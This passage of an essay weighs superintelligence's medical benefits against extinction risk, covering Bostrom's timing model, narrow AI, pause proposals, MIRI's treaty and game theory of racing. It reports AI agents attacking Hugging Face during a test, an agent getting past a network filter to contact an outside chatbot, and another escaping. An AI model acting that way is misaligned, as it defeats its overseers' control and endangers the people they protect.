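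The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because they are a group of related species and humans are a single one. A typical animal species lasts between one and ten million years, so ours is young but not obviously failing. Klotz also considers only survivors, which is the same mistake as listing only the technologies that turned out well. Almost every species that ever lived has died out, and nearly all of those lacked general intelligence. Species without such intelligence may also endanger themselves. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which poisoned many other microbes and may have helped freeze most of the planet, endangering the cyanobacteria too.

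Klotz claims only that the value of intelligence is unproven, and he accepts that understanding, beauty and moral reasoning may be worth having however long a species lasts. He also considers the objection that a clever enough species could prevent an asteroid strike, but calls it speculative. It became less speculative in 2022, when NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. By Ord's estimates, however, the danger from AI over the next century is about 100,000 times the danger from asteroids and comets.

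## Could people have the medical gains later, or from narrower AI?

People might be able to cure diseases without superintelligence, so only the medical gains it adds or brings sooner can justify its risks.

Suppose that superintelligence would stop ageing in ten years, and that ordinary research helped by narrow AI would do so in 30. At today's death rate, superintelligence would then save about 1.2 billion people, or 15% of humanity, who would otherwise die in the 20 years between. If launching it had a more than 15% chance of killing everyone, it would on average kill more people than it saved. Bostrom's limit of 97% on that risk applies only if people who turn superintelligence down never get the treatment. If the slower route had a 50% chance of working, the limit would be about 56%.

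Other research could also deliver part of the gain. The table uses Bostrom's formula and assumes 1,400 years of life after a successful launch. It changes only how many years of life people could expect without a launch.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk | With 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (as now) | 97% | 44% |
| 60 (diseases cured, ageing unchanged) | 96% | 34% |
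| 100 (ageing slowed) | 93% | 23% |
| 700 | 50% | 2% |
| 1,400 | 0% | 0% |

### Now or never?

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They think it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. But they expect that a rushed attempt would kill everyone, including the sick people it was supposed to save, so they don't think delay would lead to more deaths.

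That follows only if disaster is nearly certain. Someone who puts the risk at 10% expects a launch to go well nine times out of ten, and in those cases an earlier launch would have saved everyone who died during the delay. Humanity can try later, but a man of 85 probably wouldn't live long enough to benefit.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer an old man several alternatives to launching superintelligence immediately: ordinary medical research, such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines, narrow AI, and brain preservation, which means storing his brain after death until medicine can revive him. They argue that an AI able to make people immortal could almost surely restore a well-preserved brain. In 2018 researchers won a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that the connections between its cells were still visible under an electron microscope. But nobody knows how to reverse the effects of the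 chemical they used to fix the tissue, and no one has ever revived a preserved human brain. If preservation had a 5% chance of working, it would give the old man better odds than an immediate launch only if the launch was more than 95% likely to kill him.

### What narrow AI can do

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape a protein folds into. It learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment, often over months or years. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because parts of the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. DeepMind has published predictions for about 200 million proteins, which help chemists see where a drug might attach.

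Other systems suggest the drugs. In 2020, researchers at MIT trained a program on about 2,300 molecules, labeled by whether they stopped bacteria from growing. The program then searched thousands of other molecules and picked out halicin, an abandoned diabetes drug that killed drug-resistant bacteria in mice. Neither this program nor AlphaFold can write an email or plan an escape from human control.

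People can still misuse such programs. In 2022 a small American drug company reported that it had set its software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours the software had suggested 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. This is a serious danger, but it requires someone who wants to poison people, and governments have long experience controlling chemical weapons.

Narrow AI leaves the broad reasoning to people, who have to decide which disease to study, notice when a failed experiment is more interesting than the successful ones, and work out whether a result in mice applies to patients. For ageing, they also have to combine genetics, immunology and statistics, and decide which biomarkers to trust. Amodei's forecast of a century's progress in a decade relies on an AI that does the biologist's whole job. Without one, even researchers with excellent tools would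 still be limited by how many of them there are and how many hours they can work.

The more of a drug's development time goes to trials, the less superintelligence would add to what narrow AI can do. If a drug takes 12 years to develop and eight of those are trials, narrow AI that halved the other four years would deliver it only two years later than a superintelligence that did that work instantly. Superintelligence would add much more if it could predict what drugs do in people well enough to shorten the trials, or if a treatment for ageing needed discoveries that people would take a century to make.

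The line between narrow and general AI is also hard to draw. In 2025 the research group FutureHouse described Robin, a system that read the literature on a common cause of blindness and proposed treating it with ripasudil, an eye drop already used in Japan for glaucoma. People did the laboratory work. Robin had a narrow job, but FutureHouse built it from general language models that could also write software or persuasive letters. A laboratory could give such a system access only to biology papers and pipettes, but the system would keep its other abilities, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI systems don't always stay within such limits.

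### Computing power for cancer

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute wants AI companies to stop racing towards self-improving AI and start curing disease. In Townhall, he cites an estimate that leading developers spend less than 40% of their computing power on running their models for users. He proposes that they agree with the White House to raise that share to at least 75%, with outside evaluators checking that they comply. He also wants President Trump to direct the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI for science, towards curing cancer before the end of his term. Developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing power to the programme.

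This would put more of the existing technology to use, which is an advantage over waiting for better technology. But Thayer's 75% would cover all services to businesses, researchers and the public, so a company could meet the target by making advertisements. The limit on self-improvement also might not reduce it for long. Cutting its share of computing power from 60% to 25% would leave it with less than half as much at first, but if a company's total doubled every year, self-improvement would have as much computing power as before in about 15 months.

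Thayer suggests that the bottleneck in medical discovery may now be computation instead of ideas. Even if he is right about discovery, a cancer drug that entered trials now would usually still be in trials when the president's term ends in January 2029.

His proposal also wouldn't produce narrow AI. He wants companies to use their most capable systems to work on disease, and a system that can plan a cancer research programme can probably plan AI research too. AI agents use computing power in much the same way whether they are writing code for their successors or for a hospital, so evaluators would have to look at what the agents were doing, not just count the chips in use.

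### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom also favors a course between now and never. He advises developers to move quickly until they have AGI and then be ready to pause before deploying it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Before the system exists, safety researchers have to study weaker ones that may work differently. Once it exists, they can test it in confinement, alter it, and use its abilities to speed up their own work.

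He assumes that safety would improve very quickly for the first weeks or months after the system was ready, then quickly for about another year. Once researchers had solved the easiest problems, progress would return to its earlier pace for several years and then become very slow. He gives reasons for this pattern but no measurements.

A pause can reduce risk more after a system is built than before, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the system has a 20% chance of killing everyone when it is first ready. Researchers halve that risk in three months, halve it again over the next year, and then reduce it by 10% a year. A 15-month pause once the system is ready would lower the risk from 20% to 5%. Spending those 15 months on safety before the system existed, with risk falling by 10% a year, would have lowered it only to 17.5%. About 78 million people would die during either delay.

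Once the risk was 5%, waiting another year would reduce it by half a percentage point. That would save 40 million lives on average, but 62 million people would die in the meantime. Slowing down earlier would be no better, because a year of extra safety work before AGI would also lower the final risk by half a percentage point. Bostrom therefore finds it best to speed up in many of his scenarios. In one, AGI would normally take five years to arrive, but the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

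If the late pause brought the risk down only to 10%, the extra year beforehand would save 80 million lives on average, and going slowly would be better. So the case for hurrying depends on the late pause working well. Amodei (2026) partly supports this assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when studying the models to learn about dangerous agents was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

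Bostrom's model includes no danger before launch, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If a confined system had a 1% chance each month of escaping and killing everyone, 15 months of study would leave the total risk at about 18%, hardly better than launching at once. Developers would also have to know when to stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. They want development to stop before such a model exists, because afterwards governments would have to control every use of it as well as the training of new ones.

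A treatment for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would make a much longer wait for superintelligence sensible. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They could then spend 50 years on safety and face about the same risk of dying as in 9.5 years at the present death rate (five years at that rate, plus 45 at a tenth of it).

If the treatment gave people the full 1,400 years, they would have no medical reason to launch superintelligence, though it might still make their lives better. Suppose superintelligence would make life twice as good, and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formulas, people who don't discount the future should wait until the risk falls to about 0.3%, which would take 39 years if it started at 20%. People who discount the future at 3% should launch when the risk is about 11%, because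 they would want the better life sooner. Narrow AI could therefore be useful even if it can't replace superintelligence, because keeping people alive could give safety researchers decades more to work.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause came too early, or if no disaster followed the warnings, people might not listen later. A campaign might also turn violent or unite the industry against safety researchers. Work could move to secret laboratories, less careful countries or military projects exempt from the rules. Governments might create useless paperwork, a surveillance state or a ban that nobody lifts. The economy could suffer, and people would stay exposed to dangers that better AI might have reduced. Improved chips and algorithms could also accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden leap in AI capabilities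 when it ended.

There is some evidence that an unheeded warning about AI doesn't discredit later ones. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking developers to pause for six months. Developers didn't pause, and no catastrophe followed. Yet in 2026, according to Townhall, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the industry to slow down, and several of the industry's best-known executives agreed.

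A bigger problem is that the work could move elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they would probably gain a couple of years. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could usefully pause to work on safety while it is ahead, since such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he puts the present lead at only a few months, which is enough time for the first burst of safety progress in his model and little more.

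A pause that limits only the size of training runs does risk a sudden leap. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, after five years a run of the permitted size could achieve what would take 243 times as much computing today. Eventually people might be able to train a dangerous model on home computers. To prevent this, a long pause would have to restrict research too, which would make it more intrusive and harder to check.

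### A treaty to wait

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, propose an agreement that does restrict research. The United States and China would lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and officials would have to approve and monitor runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would prevent anyone from training another like it.

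Inspectors would track AI chips from the factory. Owners could keep no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000, outside monitored buildings. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

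People could keep using existing models, and the plan makes exceptions for safe AI with a specific purpose. AlphaFold 2 took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations to train, by outside estimates, so a laboratory could build a similar model without permission. But ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took slightly more than 10^24 and would have needed an exception, even though it works only with proteins. How much narrow AI could do for medicine during the wait would depend on which models officials exempted.

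Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their power to monitor computers and researchers. They think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule than the agreement does, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence. They also accept that a covert project could make the agreement fail, and that governments were not willing to sign one.

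They call a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable but don't calculate how many people would die without the medicine. A 20-year halt would have to lower the risk by about 15 percentage points to save as many people as died during it, assuming superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths and nothing else could have prevented any. If people developed good treatments during the halt, a smaller reduction would be enough. The authors would readily accept that a halt could lower the risk by 15 points, since they expect success to be unlikely without a long delay. Someone who starts from a 10% risk couldn't justify the halt on these grounds alone, but might still support it out of concern for future generations.

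Time may also be running out for their plan, which is supposed to stop development before AI can do much of the work of building better AI. By September 2026, Amodei thought AI across the industry was starting to reach that point.

### Would rivals agree to stop?

Critics of a moratorium say that each country would do better by racing, whatever its rivals did. Roussel and colleagues use a two-state model to calculate when that stops being true. In the model, racing is faster than pausing but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both states. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and in the harshest version the loser gets 0.

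If the states are equally capable and fairly sure what it takes to win, the formulas give two thresholds. When a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both states race. When it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other doesn't. In between, each wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, so inspections could determine whether they race or pause. If losing the race were worth 0.3 times as much as winning, instead of nothing, the thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

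Most people would say extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning a race is good. But in this model, a state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe, which a real moratorium would not guarantee. Leaders also act on the risk they perceive, so a president who thinks the danger is exaggerated will race. Roussel and colleagues add that a party facing an election may care more about short-term gains than the country's long-term interest.

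They see signs that governments are taking the danger more seriously, such as President Biden's October 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step towards the trust the model requires but doesn't slow AI development.

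### The pauses of 2026

In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic favoured a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Anthropic loosely modelled its proposal on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles, the best known of which, signed in 1987, led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy almost 2,700 missiles under inspection. An AI pause would be harder to verify, because AI models, unlike missiles, can be copied from one computer to another, which makes them difficult to count.

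After the Hugging Face attack, companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on training meant to prepare its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and for several weeks stopped using its riskier training environments.

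On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had access to tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved a model due for release in October.

These halts show that companies can stop valuable work at short notice without a treaty. But the first ones lasted only weeks, so they aren't evidence that a company would give up its lead. Three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another agent got out. The halt may still have prevented something worse, but two weeks evidently wasn't long enough to solve the problem.

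In his September essay, Amodei called for measures short of a pause. He wanted companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian countries. He believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted to use the time for safer operations, better testing and research into what happens inside models, while restricting China's access to advanced chips.

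A year or two is close to the pause that is often optimal in Bostrom's model, and it would lead to far fewer deaths than decades of waiting. Whether it would be enough depends on how fast safety work progresses, which Amodei can't measure any better than Bostrom can. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk agreed with Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. That could delay any medical benefits for patients without adding much safety, because the systems would still be in the laboratories where the worst incidents had begun.

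In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2 December), thezvi replied that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice this in time. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that every relevant country joined, since only the first of Amodei's three reasons depends on rivals continuing to build AI.

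Evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, but thezvi says AI companies are not giving them as much access as employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. If companies that invited evaluators in won't show them everything, American and Chinese inspectors would find it even harder to get full access to laboratories in each other's countries.
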